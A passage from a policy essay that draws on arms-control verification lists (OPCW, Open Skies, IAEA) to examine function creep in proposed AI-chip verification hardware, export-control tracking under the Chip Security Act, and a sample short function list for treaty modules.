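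These requests were very different. The flow monitor had one function, to show whether the flow was on or off, and it recorded the times. The camera specification called for a system that inspectors could expand cheaply. For comparison, the cameras at START's monitoring posts had a fixed field of view that both sides had agreed on.

The Secretariat resubmitted the sun hat, duct tape and miner's lamp in April 1999, this time to the Executive Council, the smaller body of states that meets between Conferences. It also resubmitted a compressor for filling the inspectors' air cylinders, which would have let it avoid shipping full cylinders as dangerous goods. The states did not approve any of the four items until November 2010.

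| Requested in October 1998 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Laser printers, which a 4-kilogram weight limit effectively ruled out | A model was in use by December 1999 |
| Digital imaging for instant cameras | Council decision in October 2008; first model usable in December 2009 |
| Acoustic coupler, for connecting equipment through a telephone handset | Usable from April 2010, as a component of the fax machine and the secure telephone |
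| Sun hat, duct tape, miner's lamp and air compressor | Approved in November 2010 |
| Closed-circuit cameras, trackers, flow monitors and 3-D imaging | No entry of their own in 2010 |

The delay to the digital camera caused practical problems. An instant camera does not fit well in a protective bag, so in a contaminated area both the camera and its prints became contaminated. A 35-millimetre camera could go in a bag, but somebody then had to develop the film, which risked exposing the plant's secrets. A bagged digital camera avoided both problems.

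Some changes did get through in the meantime. The 2010 list cites decisions on sampling kits from 2004 and 2006, on the mass spectrometer and its supplies from 2007 and 2008, and on a temperature logger from 2004. The Council made most of these decisions, and they concerned equipment already on the list. The full Conference approved the temperature logger, which was a new entry. Additions, which included items as simple as a sun hat, seem to have had a harder route in practice than revisions.

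In April 2008 a review conference asked the OPCW Secretariat to re-examine the whole list and stressed that the states should be able to adjust it "promptly as items become obsolete". The re-examination took 31 months. It covered even duct tape, which the OPCW noted inspectors still needed for taping their protective suits. The Secretariat consulted its Scientific Advisory Board, sent a draft to the Council in March 2010, and issued corrections in September after member states proposed amendments. The Council recommended the result in October and the Conference adopted it on 30 November.

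The 2010 list records only that the states had never approved the duct tape, so it is hard to know who held it up. Perhaps some government objected to the monitoring equipment in the original request, and that delayed the harmless items too. Or perhaps no delegation thought items like hats were worth its time. The convention allowed the Conference to settle the matter by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a formal veto, but the organisation's habit of seeking consensus may have had much the same effect as one.

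Some inspectors probably wore unapproved hats before 2010. If escorts quietly tolerated this, that was sensible, but it is a bad habit in a system that depends on people taking the list seriously, because an escort who has ignored the list for a hat may find it awkward to cite the list when an inspector brings an unapproved radio.

### A month's notice for a tablet

Once an entry is on the chemical list, the Secretariat needs no further vote to buy new models that fit it. The OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016) lists when the Secretariat notified states of each model and when inspectors could legally use it, usually about 30 days later. States can use that time to arrange to examine the equipment.

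This works well for tripods and seals, but some models fit their entries only loosely. The entry for a "portable camcorder and player" includes a Samsung tablet notified in 2013 and an Apple iPad Mini notified in 2014. The Secretariat presumably wanted them for controlling cameras or playing back recordings. But an ordinary tablet is also a computer with a camera, microphone and radio links, so unless the Secretariat disabled these, the tablets added several capabilities that a 1997 camcorder did not have.

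The entry for a night-vision scope includes a thermal camera. Most night-vision scopes amplify faint light, but a thermal camera detects heat, so at a chemical plant it could show which tanks and pipes are warm and therefore which parts of the plant have been running. That might be very useful to an inspector and unwelcome to a company. Under the INF excess-function test, an escort could at least have questioned the heat detection, but here a thermal camera became usable 27 days after the notice.

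A month is also too short to discover some problems. In August 2015 the Secretariat notified states of encrypted telephones from Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA had secretly owned the company for decades, at first together with West German intelligence, and had used rigged machines to read other governments' messages. This does not show that anyone had tampered with the OPCW's telephones, but if someone had, a state that checked one against the specification during the notice period would have had little chance of finding out.

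The chemical list therefore had a slow rule for new entries and a fast rule for new models, which gave the Secretariat a strong reason to fit new equipment into old entries. Adding a hat as a new entry took twelve years, while bringing in a tablet as a model of camcorder took about a month. The states could have examined the tablet more closely, but no procedure required them to decide whether it belonged under the camcorder entry.

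### The Open Skies cameras

The Open Skies Treaty limited what the pictures could show instead of listing particular cameras. Aircraft could carry four categories of sensor, and the treaty set the finest detail each could record on the ground:

| Sensor | Finest permitted ground resolution |
|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared line scanners | 50 centimetres |
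| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres |

A resolution of 30 centimetres is enough to tell a tank from a truck, but it leaves out most smaller features. The parties enforced this limit mainly through altitude. Experts photographed test targets on the ground to work out the lowest height at which each camera could fly without resolving detail finer than 30 centimetres. A camera that resolves 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, for example, has to fly at roughly 2,000. A state that bought a better lens therefore had to fly higher, which gave it pictures that covered more ground but showed no more detail.

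This limit worked well for ordinary replacements, but less well when the members wanted to move from film to digital cameras as film and the means of processing it became harder to obtain. The treaty's calibration methods were designed for film. Software can sharpen a digital image after the flight, and a digital sensor may record differences in brightness that film would lose. The members had to agree on new ways to measure resolution and handle the data. Their commission decides by consensus, and the change took years. Russia was flying digital cameras while American aircraft still used film.

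Each aircraft also had to pass an examination by experts from the other members. In September 2018 they examined the Tu-214ON, a new Russian aircraft with digital sensors. The American delegation refused to sign the certification, and Russian officials complained that it had given no explanation. Later that month the United States reversed its decision, and the aircraft was certified for flights.

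The examination was meant to catch excess capabilities, and the Americans had good reason to be cautious about digital equipment. But when one side refuses equipment without giving a reason, the other side doesn't know what to fix. At Votkinsk, the Soviet objections were at least specific enough for engineers to resolve in five days.

Consensus caused a larger problem that year. A dispute between Russia and Georgia, unrelated to the cameras, prevented the members from agreeing on how to share out the flights for 2018, so the regular flights stopped for the whole year. When every state can veto routine decisions, any state can use its veto in an unrelated dispute.

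The United States left the treaty in November 2020, mainly citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021.

### When the short list missed a weapons programme

The chemical and Open Skies cases show the harm caused by delaying a repair, but delaying an addition can cause much more. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly.

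Routine safeguards were designed mainly to check that the nuclear material a state had declared was still where it should be. Inspectors counted items, weighed samples, read seals and reviewed camera recordings at agreed points in declared facilities. They could do all this correctly and still have little chance of finding material that Iraq had never declared.

In 1993 the IAEA began a review of the whole system, called Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. One of the new tools was *environmental sampling*, in which an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Even well-run enrichment plants release uranium particles, which are very difficult to clean up completely. If a plant has declared enrichment to only 5 per cent, particles enriched to 60 per cent would need an explanation.

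Environmental sampling reveals a great deal, and the only equipment that must be trusted at the site is a cloth, a pair of clean gloves and a bag. The laboratory needs far more. Sampling also carries a risk for the inspected state, because the particles may reveal past work unrelated to the present inspection. A list that excluded every tool with an excess function might well have excluded this one.

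The IAEA divided the new measures according to the authority they required. It could use some, including sampling at places its inspectors were already entitled to visit, under its existing agreements. Others needed new legal powers, and in May 1997 its Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol that each state could accept or decline. Well over a hundred states have accepted it. The protocol also provides for wide-area sampling, but the IAEA may not request it until the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

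Programme 93+2 made the function list much longer, but it was not creep, because the IAEA could point to a specific failure, reviewed the measures together, and asked states for new consent where the old agreements did not give it enough authority. The process took six years from the discoveries in Iraq to the model protocol, which was less time than it took to add duct tape to the chemical list. States took longer to bring their own protocols into force.

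### Does a veto prevent creep?

The obvious defence against creep is to give every party a veto, so that the inspected party can keep any function off the list simply by refusing it. There is some evidence that this works. The INF memorandum's portable list gained a flashlight and a compass, and the chemical list did not gain the trackers or the rotating cameras. Anyone who feared that the trackers and cameras would collect too much can count the slow procedure as a success.

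But a veto applies to one proposal at a time, and creep also happens one addition at a time. Unanimity makes each addition harder to pass, but it does not require anyone to review the whole list. The host of the gate camera in the opening example could have vetoed each addition, but it never had to vote on the combination.

A veto also blocks repairs as easily as additions, which can hurt the inspected party too. If duct tape is vetoed, a foreign inspector may be injured at its plant, and if a digital camera is vetoed, undeveloped film of its equipment has to go to a laboratory. If the listed equipment eventually stops working, inspectors can no longer take the measurements, even though the list has stayed short.

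Package deals weaken the veto further. Suppose inspectors ask in one document for a replacement battery, a corrected test and a microphone. The inspected party wants the first two because faulty equipment could lead to a false accusation. It may accept the microphone to get them, especially if the other side offers something valuable elsewhere in the negotiations. In other cases, a state that dislikes one item holds up the rest.

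The 2010 chemical list was a package of 93 entries. It included a hand-held satellite telephone that the states had never approved before, along with essential equipment such as sampling kits and gas masks. Earlier that year, states could object to individual items by suggesting amendments, but by the final vote, rejecting the telephone would also have delayed the masks.

One advantage of a package is that the states must look at the whole list. The Secretariat gave written reasons for many of its changes beside the entries concerned. But it gave no reasons for keeping old entries, so new items, such as a hat, had to be justified more than old ones. One result was that the 35-millimetre film camera stayed on the list. By 2016 the inspectors no longer used the only model they had bought for it.

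### Separate tracks, expiry dates and exchanges

If a single rule for repairs and additions causes problems, the parties can write a separate rule for each, which has been the most common remedy. The INF substitution clause, the Council's decisions on chemical equipment and the IAEA's division of Programme 93+2 all made some changes easier than others.

Deciding which track a change belongs on is hard, because the party that wants a new function will call it a repair. The INF clause left that decision to both parties, which protected the inspected party but also let it delay a real repair. The chemical weapons rules mostly leave the decision to the Secretariat. This is quick, but it let a thermal camera be admitted as a night-vision scope. A stricter test would admit a replacement to the fast track only if it had no capability that the old item lacked. Hardly any modern computer would pass,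 so the parties would also need a way to remove or disable the extra capabilities and check the result.

Expiry dates can also remove entries that stay on a list because nobody bothers to drop them. Arms-control agreements have mostly applied expiry dates to whole monitoring systems. When START expired in December 2009, permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended. New START did not restore it, so the long equipment lists in Annex 9 disappeared. The negotiators had to decide afresh which inspections they wanted, and they chose fewer.

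After START I expired, neither side could carry out inspections for 14 months, until New START entered into force. An expiry date gives leverage to whichever party is happier without monitoring. The risk is smaller if the date applies to only some provisions. For example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's protocol gave each side some extra rights to use the hydrodynamic method for the first five years only. If negotiators had failed to extend those rights, the rest of the protocol would have stayed in force.

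The parties could also remove one function for each one they add. None of the four agreements in the table makes this a general rule, but the INF memorandum came close in two places. At Magna, Soviet inspectors looked inside containers instead of X-raying them. If they had later brought in a scanner, they would have lost that access once the scanner was working and at least nine months had passed. The memorandum also let the parties weigh vehicles at both sites instead of opening them, after six months' notice and agreement on the scales.

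These exchanges make sense because both methods are used to answer the same question, and the inspected party gives up one kind of access when it accepts another. A general rule that any new function must replace an existing one would be easier to exploit. In the plutonium example, replacing the symmetry test with a uranium test would keep the list at six functions but probably give both parties more to examine.

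## The functions proposed for AI verification hardware

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of chips that run together for months. A treaty that limited this training would need some way to find out what the chips were doing, and researchers have proposed many functions for the hardware that would report on them. Most of this hardware does not exist yet, so governments could agree on a short function list before anyone builds it. But researchers can also easily add functions to a design that exists only on paper.

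*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Ansari drew the ratings from published work and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The table below sorts the main proposals into nine functions and uses those ratings.

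| Function | Fact it establishes | Treaty rule that needs it | Main parts or code | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Which chip sent a report | Register of AI chips | Secret key and signing circuit, already in some chips | Near-term; R&D if it must resist a government |
| Tamper reporting | Whether someone has tried to open the module | Any rule that relies on the module | Sealed enclosure and sensors | R&D |
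| Counting computation | How many operations a chip has performed | Cap on the computation used in training | Protected counter | R&D |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Chips stay at declared sites | Software on the chip and several dozen outside servers | Near-term; R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Classifying workloads | Whether a chip is training a model | Ban on large training runs | Classifier, with access to measurements or memory | Deployable if the owner cooperates; near-term if not |
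| Limiting links | That chips cannot exchange data quickly outside a small group | Ban on large training runs | Limits in the chip or the network equipment | Speculative in the chip; near-term outside it |
| Licensing | That an authority has approved further use | Approval before large training runs | Licence checker and usage allowance | R&D |
| Remote disabling | None; it stops the chip | Enforcement after a violation | Circuits that block essential logic | R&D |
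| Updatable rules | None; it changes the other functions | Rules that nobody has written yet | Programmable processor and update system | R&D |

### What the functions involve

Most of the other functions depend on signed identity. The party checking a chip sends it a new random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, already has keys fused into it at the factory and can sign reports about its own state. Those features protect cloud customers who share hardware, but a treaty module would have to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory.

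Proposals add an enclosure that detects tampering. In some designs, the enclosure also wipes the module's secrets or blows tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Either response goes well beyond reporting, and a false alarm would destroy expensive hardware. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for hardware that makes tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Under that standard, a module that only reports tampering might be enough.

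A location check times the signed exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the question left, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, warns that someone who extracts the chip's secret key could fake its location, presumably by putting another device with the same key near the server.

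The H100's existing operation counters could be used to measure computation, but they were meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. A separate *guarantee processor* in a tamper-proof enclosure could instead monitor all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. James Petrie, a researcher who has worked on several of these designs, also proposed spreading small security blocks across the chip itself. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use about 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Each block would still have roughly ten times as many transistors as the 6502, the old processor that Kütt and Glaser chose because people could examine it.

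Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

A count of operations also does not show what the work was for, since a climate simulation can perform an enormous number too. Classifiers are designed to identify training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests covering ten types of model, they were right 95 per cent of the time. If the error rate were the same for permitted work, 1,000 permitted jobs would still produce 50 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who disguises the work. A module could do better by comparing the chip's memory with the workload its owner declared, but it would then be reading the AI model itself, which may be the owner's most valuable secret.

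Link limits are meant to make a large training run impractical. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes per exchange. One proposal would cap the links between groups of chips at 1 gigabyte per second, so each exchange would take 20 seconds. Answering users' questions requires moving much less data, because the inputs and outputs are mostly text.

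One proposed function is to limit the speed of links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site. Ansari is more doubtful about this approach, because new training methods need less communication between chips. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

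A licensed chip works properly only while it holds a current, signed licence. In one scheme, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its performance. An authority that can refuse to renew a licence can therefore switch the chip off for most purposes. Remote disabling needs hardly any new parts once licensing is on the function list, just as the age test for plutonium needed hardly any once the function before it was on the list. But remote disabling is a very different thing to agree to, because monitoring equipment such as CargoScan could photograph a missile but not disable it.

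### How many functions the proposals bundle

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their measures into categories. Seven of the categories for controlling known chips, not counting cameras, need special hardware or firmware. One of the seven, proof of training, is not in the table above. It requires the developer to keep records during training so that inspectors can repeat parts of the training and compare the results.

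| Proposal | Hardware categories included | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | On-chip checks, off-chip checks, proof of training, link limits, speed or precision limits, off-switches, licensing | 7 |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence, 2025 | On-chip checks, off-chip checks, link limits, speed or precision limits, off-switches | 5 |
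| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | On-chip checks, off-chip checks, proof of training, link limits, licensing | 5 |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | On-chip checks, off-chip checks, proof of training | 3 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Proof of training, link limits, off-switches | 3 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Link limits, licensing | 2 |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | Off-switches | 1 |
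| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | None | 0 |

These numbers are only a rough guide. Scher and Thiergart surveyed options, so a high count does not mean they want all seven in one treaty. The categories also vary in size, since "on-chip checks" could mean one signed report or a dozen functions. Ansari describes a cap, proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, that halts a chip after a set number of operations, and this doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven.

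The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a better test because it is written for states to sign. Article VII requires the parties to accept continuous verification of how declared clusters use their chips. The methods include inspectors, on-chip mechanisms, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The on-chip mechanisms include remote deactivation, which would let the agreement's Executive Council disable chips if nobody can verify compliance. The article also provides for limits on numerical precision (how many digits a chip uses in its arithmetic), because AI work can use less precise numbers than much scientific computing.

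Article VII does not settle which functions each device will have. It puts the agreement's technical body (the CTB) in charge of developing better monitoring technology and refers to "other CTB-approved verification mechanisms". START's "other equipment" entries were just as open, but they required the parties to agree.

Individual hardware designs vary even more. Petrie's security blocks combine three of the nine functions in the first table: a usage allowance that counts down, a licence check and a way to disable the chip. A FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) could provide all nine. Its guarantee processor would authenticate data, respond to tampering, count operations, check location and compare a chip's memory with a declared workload. It could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, enforce licences, stop the chip and run new rules.

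### Programmable modules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, introduces the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) in a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the guarantee processor, its secure enclosure and its cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider both building these into new chips and retrofitting them to existing ones.

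Advocates want the processor to be programmable because nobody knows which rules governments will want by the time the hardware is in use. The long development times make this a serious argument. On the estimate above, an on-chip mechanism would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that rate continued, training runs would be roughly 2,000 to 65,000 times as large by the time the mechanism was widespread, so a cap built into the chip today would be useless.

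That example overstates the need for programmability, though. A fixed-function counter can have an adjustable cap, and changing the cap doesn't add to the function list.

A better example for the advocates is that developers can get round a cap by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, enlarging a model after its official training, or shifting computation from training to use. Changing a counter's cap would not catch all of these methods, and a fixed module that lacked the right function might have to be replaced across a whole fleet of chips.

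Security flaws are another good reason for updates. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, was meant to keep secrets even from the computer's owner. Researchers found a series of attacks on it, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A treaty module would probably have flaws too, and nobody could repair them without a way to update the module.

The argument against a programmable module is that it has no fixed function list to examine. As with Brotz and colleagues' reprogrammable barrier, certifying the hardware once would not cover later programs. The trusted base also grows to include the update system and the keys of everyone who can approve an update. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs such as OpenTitan for the guarantee processor, so that anyone can examine them. That would help people check the processor, but they could not learn from its design what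 later programs will do.

Flexible hardware could also encourage requirement creep before a treaty exists. If governments have only one chance in several years to change the chips, every agency will want its function in the first version. A programmable processor makes these requests easy to accept, because an extra function adds code but no visible parts. Supporters of flexible hardware can fairly reply that a fixed design creates the same pressure, perhaps more, because nobody could add a missing function later.

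Multiparty approval is the usual answer to worries about updates. Petrie and colleagues propose operating licences that need signatures from all or a majority of a defined group of governments, and the same method could apply to updates. The module would store each government's public key and reject any program without enough valid signatures, so no single government or chip company could add a function alone.

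Requiring several governments to sign each program protects well against a secret update from a rival, but it does less to prevent requirement creep. If five governments hold keys and any three can approve a program, the other two may have to host a function they voted against. If all five must sign, any one of them can block a new function, but also a security repair, just as vetoes in arms control blocked repairs to worn-out equipment. Signatures also prove only that governments approved a file, so each government would still have to examine the file before signing.

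Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what happens if one government does not respond. If chips kept running under the old rules, a government could delay an update by not responding, and if they stopped, it could shut them down the same way.

The best argument for a fixed module is therefore that both sides have less to check and it changes less, but this holds only if they choose the right functions at the start. The best argument for a programmable module, whose functions can be changed later, is that they probably won't choose the right ones.

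### Moving functions off the chip

Some proposals put less on the chip, which avoids part of this argument. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps that intercept data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

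Baker and colleagues intend each complete layer to verify compliance by itself, with several together as insurance. Negotiators therefore have a reason to refuse some on-chip functions, because another layer may already establish the same fact. But the design could also justify a very long list of functions if the parties want all six layers. They warn that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably be open to circumvention until there is much more research.

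Network equipment is easier to replace than a circuit inside a chip, and the parties can design it for security without redesigning the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that captures the traffic entering and leaving a cluster and processes it for later verification. The device, which is still a schematic design, is meant to work without a processor that both sides already trust.

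A gateway may have a short function list, but depending on where it taps the traffic, it could intercept the model, its training data or users' messages. Someone also has to check that the traffic matches the declared work. One method is to repeat part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Moving the checks to a gateway makes the chip simpler but requires more trusted equipment elsewhere.

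Inspectors can fully replace several of the hardware functions. They can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the host allowed access. Remote disabling may be the easiest to replace. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut power to every chip in a controlled facility from a single point. Inspectors could watch the operator do this and check that the power stays off. The host would still have to cooperate, but the other side would learn a great deal if it refused in front of inspectors.

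Inspections are expensive, however, and they would require more inspectors if dangerous models became possible with fewer chips, because there would be more sites to visit. Many governments would also hate having foreign officials permanently inside their most important data centres. A small module that reports a few facts might be less intrusive.

None of this equipment monitors undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Adding functions to the module would not help with chips that don't have one.

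### The US Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have been writing requirements for chips sold abroad. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can move chips there after a legal sale to another country. The Chip Security Act is meant to help detect this smuggling.

U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) began with one function, location verification, and then ordered the Commerce Department to study others. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version in May 2025, and the House text changed considerably over the following year. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the version that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

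| | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification for exported AI chips | A mechanism that reliably shows whether chips have been illegally diverted |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Ways to comply | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security | The same, with site audits, company attestations and location checks by signal among the listed examples |
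| Further methods to study | Tamper prevention, workload verification, changing how illicitly acquired chips work, and any other suitable method | Tamper prevention and any other suitable method |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It may require it |

The newer text is narrower in important ways. An exporter might comply through audits, without adding any function to the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from that July, shows some of the narrowing. It replaces "additional mechanisms" with "enhancement" and changes the target from unauthorised use, access or exploitation to diversion.

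The June 2026 text still lets Commerce require "additional mechanisms" after a later review. The first review is due within two years of enactment, and three more follow at yearly intervals. Commerce must examine tamper prevention and any other method it considers appropriate against unauthorised use. Workload verification is no longer listed by name, but it could return under that phrase. This is close to a timetable for requirement creep, because Commerce considers at each review what would improve the mechanisms. To limit this, the text requires Commerce to analyse the costs and new vulnerabilities, and lets it waive requirements that burden American competitiveness too much, subject to further conditions.

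The text also says nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which restricts where a chip will work) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Because this wording is not a ban, a literal reading leaves open whether Commerce could choose to require such a feature under its power to add mechanisms.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* page. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the final defence bill with minimal changes. The final text had not come out, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

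Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But shortly before the article appeared, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. It is now hard to argue that location tracking is infeasible, although tracking a customer who cooperates is easier than tracking a smuggler.

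The audits have weaknesses too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a dishonest owner might have time to move chips back before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this objection does not depend on it.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for documents, but the statement TRT World quotes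 does not describe a specific backdoor.

Nvidia replied within a week with a post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the post also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for built-in controls, which it called a gift to hackers.

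Nvidia's security argument is reasonable, because an attacker who stole control of a remote off-switch could disable chips in hospitals as well as AI laboratories. But Nvidia's denial could not settle the Chinese complaint. A customer cannot confirm from a blog post that a chip with 80 billion transistors lacks a function, and Nvidia would presumably be reluctant to reveal enough of its design for China to check.

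The regulator had reason for suspicion whether or not it found a backdoor, because American politicians were openly proposing to add tracking, and the May 2025 bill ordered a study of how to change illegally acquired chips. The public statements offer little evidence about whether the H20 already had such a feature.

The suspicion has lasted, though some buyers seem undeterred. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found procurement notices in which Chinese organisations with military links requested Nvidia chips or matching specifications, despite the regulators' concerns.

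### Export controls and treaty equipment

An export-control feature and a treaty module could use the same location check but be politically very different. Under the Chip Security Act, one government sets the requirements, receives the reports and decides what to add. The June 2026 text excludes chips in the United States, so American data centres would not host the equipment that foreign ones must accept. The Act therefore lacks the reciprocity that made Soviet and American negotiators cautious about each other's scanners.

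The seller's leverage also has limits. An American export rule applies to chips that American companies design, but an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips", and a treaty would have to cover those too. American inspectors would then have to check whether a Chinese-made module was genuine, and would need the kind of access that Nvidia's customers in China do not have.

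Export controls could still help a treaty by showing whether location checks work on real chips. But they would also leave American tracking software on those chips. If a chip carried both that software and a treaty module, Chinese officials would have to certify both, even if the treaty never used the tracking software. The INF Treaty's excess-function test would have given them grounds to send the chip back.

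## Drafting a short function list for AI verification hardware

The annex in this section illustrates what a short function list for AI verification modules might look like. It is drawn from arms-control precedents, and no government or research group has proposed it.

Suppose several states sign a treaty that caps any single training run at 10^26 operations. Each party registers its AI chips, declares the large jobs it runs on them, and promises not to interfere with the verification modules, which are small boards fitted beside the chips. Each module counts its chip's operations, and inspectors compare the count with the declared jobs, a method that Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". If the declared jobs explain nearly all the operations, too few are left over for a secret training run. Because the count can't show what the chip was doing, inspectors would also need to check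 that the declared jobs are real, for example by repeating parts of them.

The illustration also assumes that engineers can build a counter the chip's owner cannot fool, which nobody has yet done.

### The clauses

> The module performs the three functions in this table and no others. No function may change what the AI chip does.

| Function | Obligation it checks | What the weekly report contains |
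|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Register every AI chip | The chip's number and two signatures |
| Operation count | Declare large jobs and stay under the training cap | A whole number from 0 to 100, the percentage of the chip's weekly maximum |
| Tamper report | Leave the modules alone | "Intact" or "opened" |

Apart from the chip's number and the signatures, a report can take only 202 values, because it combines one of 101 counts with one of two tamper states. This information is enough to check the accounts and reveals very little about the model.

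If each module rounded its weekly figure down to a whole percentage point, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide up to 1,000 chips' worth of work every week. Each module should therefore carry the dropped fraction into the following week. The amount hidden over a year would then be less than one percentage point out of 5,200, or about 19 chips' worth. The INF memorandum on FAS's site allowed much more leeway, accepting any weight or dimension within 3 per cent of the declared figure. A missile 3 per cent longer than declared is still recognisable as the same missile, but a 3 per cent tolerance in this data centre would cover 3,000 chips.

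> The inspected party collects the week's reports and hands them over in one file a day later. Each signature method allows exactly one valid signature per report. Loosening any limit counts as adding a function.

The day's delay keeps a signed identity from doubling as a location check by making the chip's response time useless for that purpose. The inspected party controls the delay. The rule on signatures stops a module from hiding a message in its choice between several valid signatures, as Simmons feared for the missile silos. An unattended module needs signatures from the first day, whereas the INF negotiators could postpone this problem because their memorandum allowed either side to later install devices for authenticating data, once both had agreed on the devices' characteristics and use.

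> The module contains only the parts and circuits in the agreed drawings. Nobody can rewrite its program.

Nobody can list everything a circuit might be able to do, but engineers can compare the circuit with a drawing, which is a narrower version of the INF excess-function test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes even this comparison as an open research problem for modern chips, so the module would have to be simple, with transistors large enough to examine.

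> The inspected party picks 300 modules at random from every batch, takes them apart and keeps them. The inspecting party may do the same before installation and once a year afterwards.

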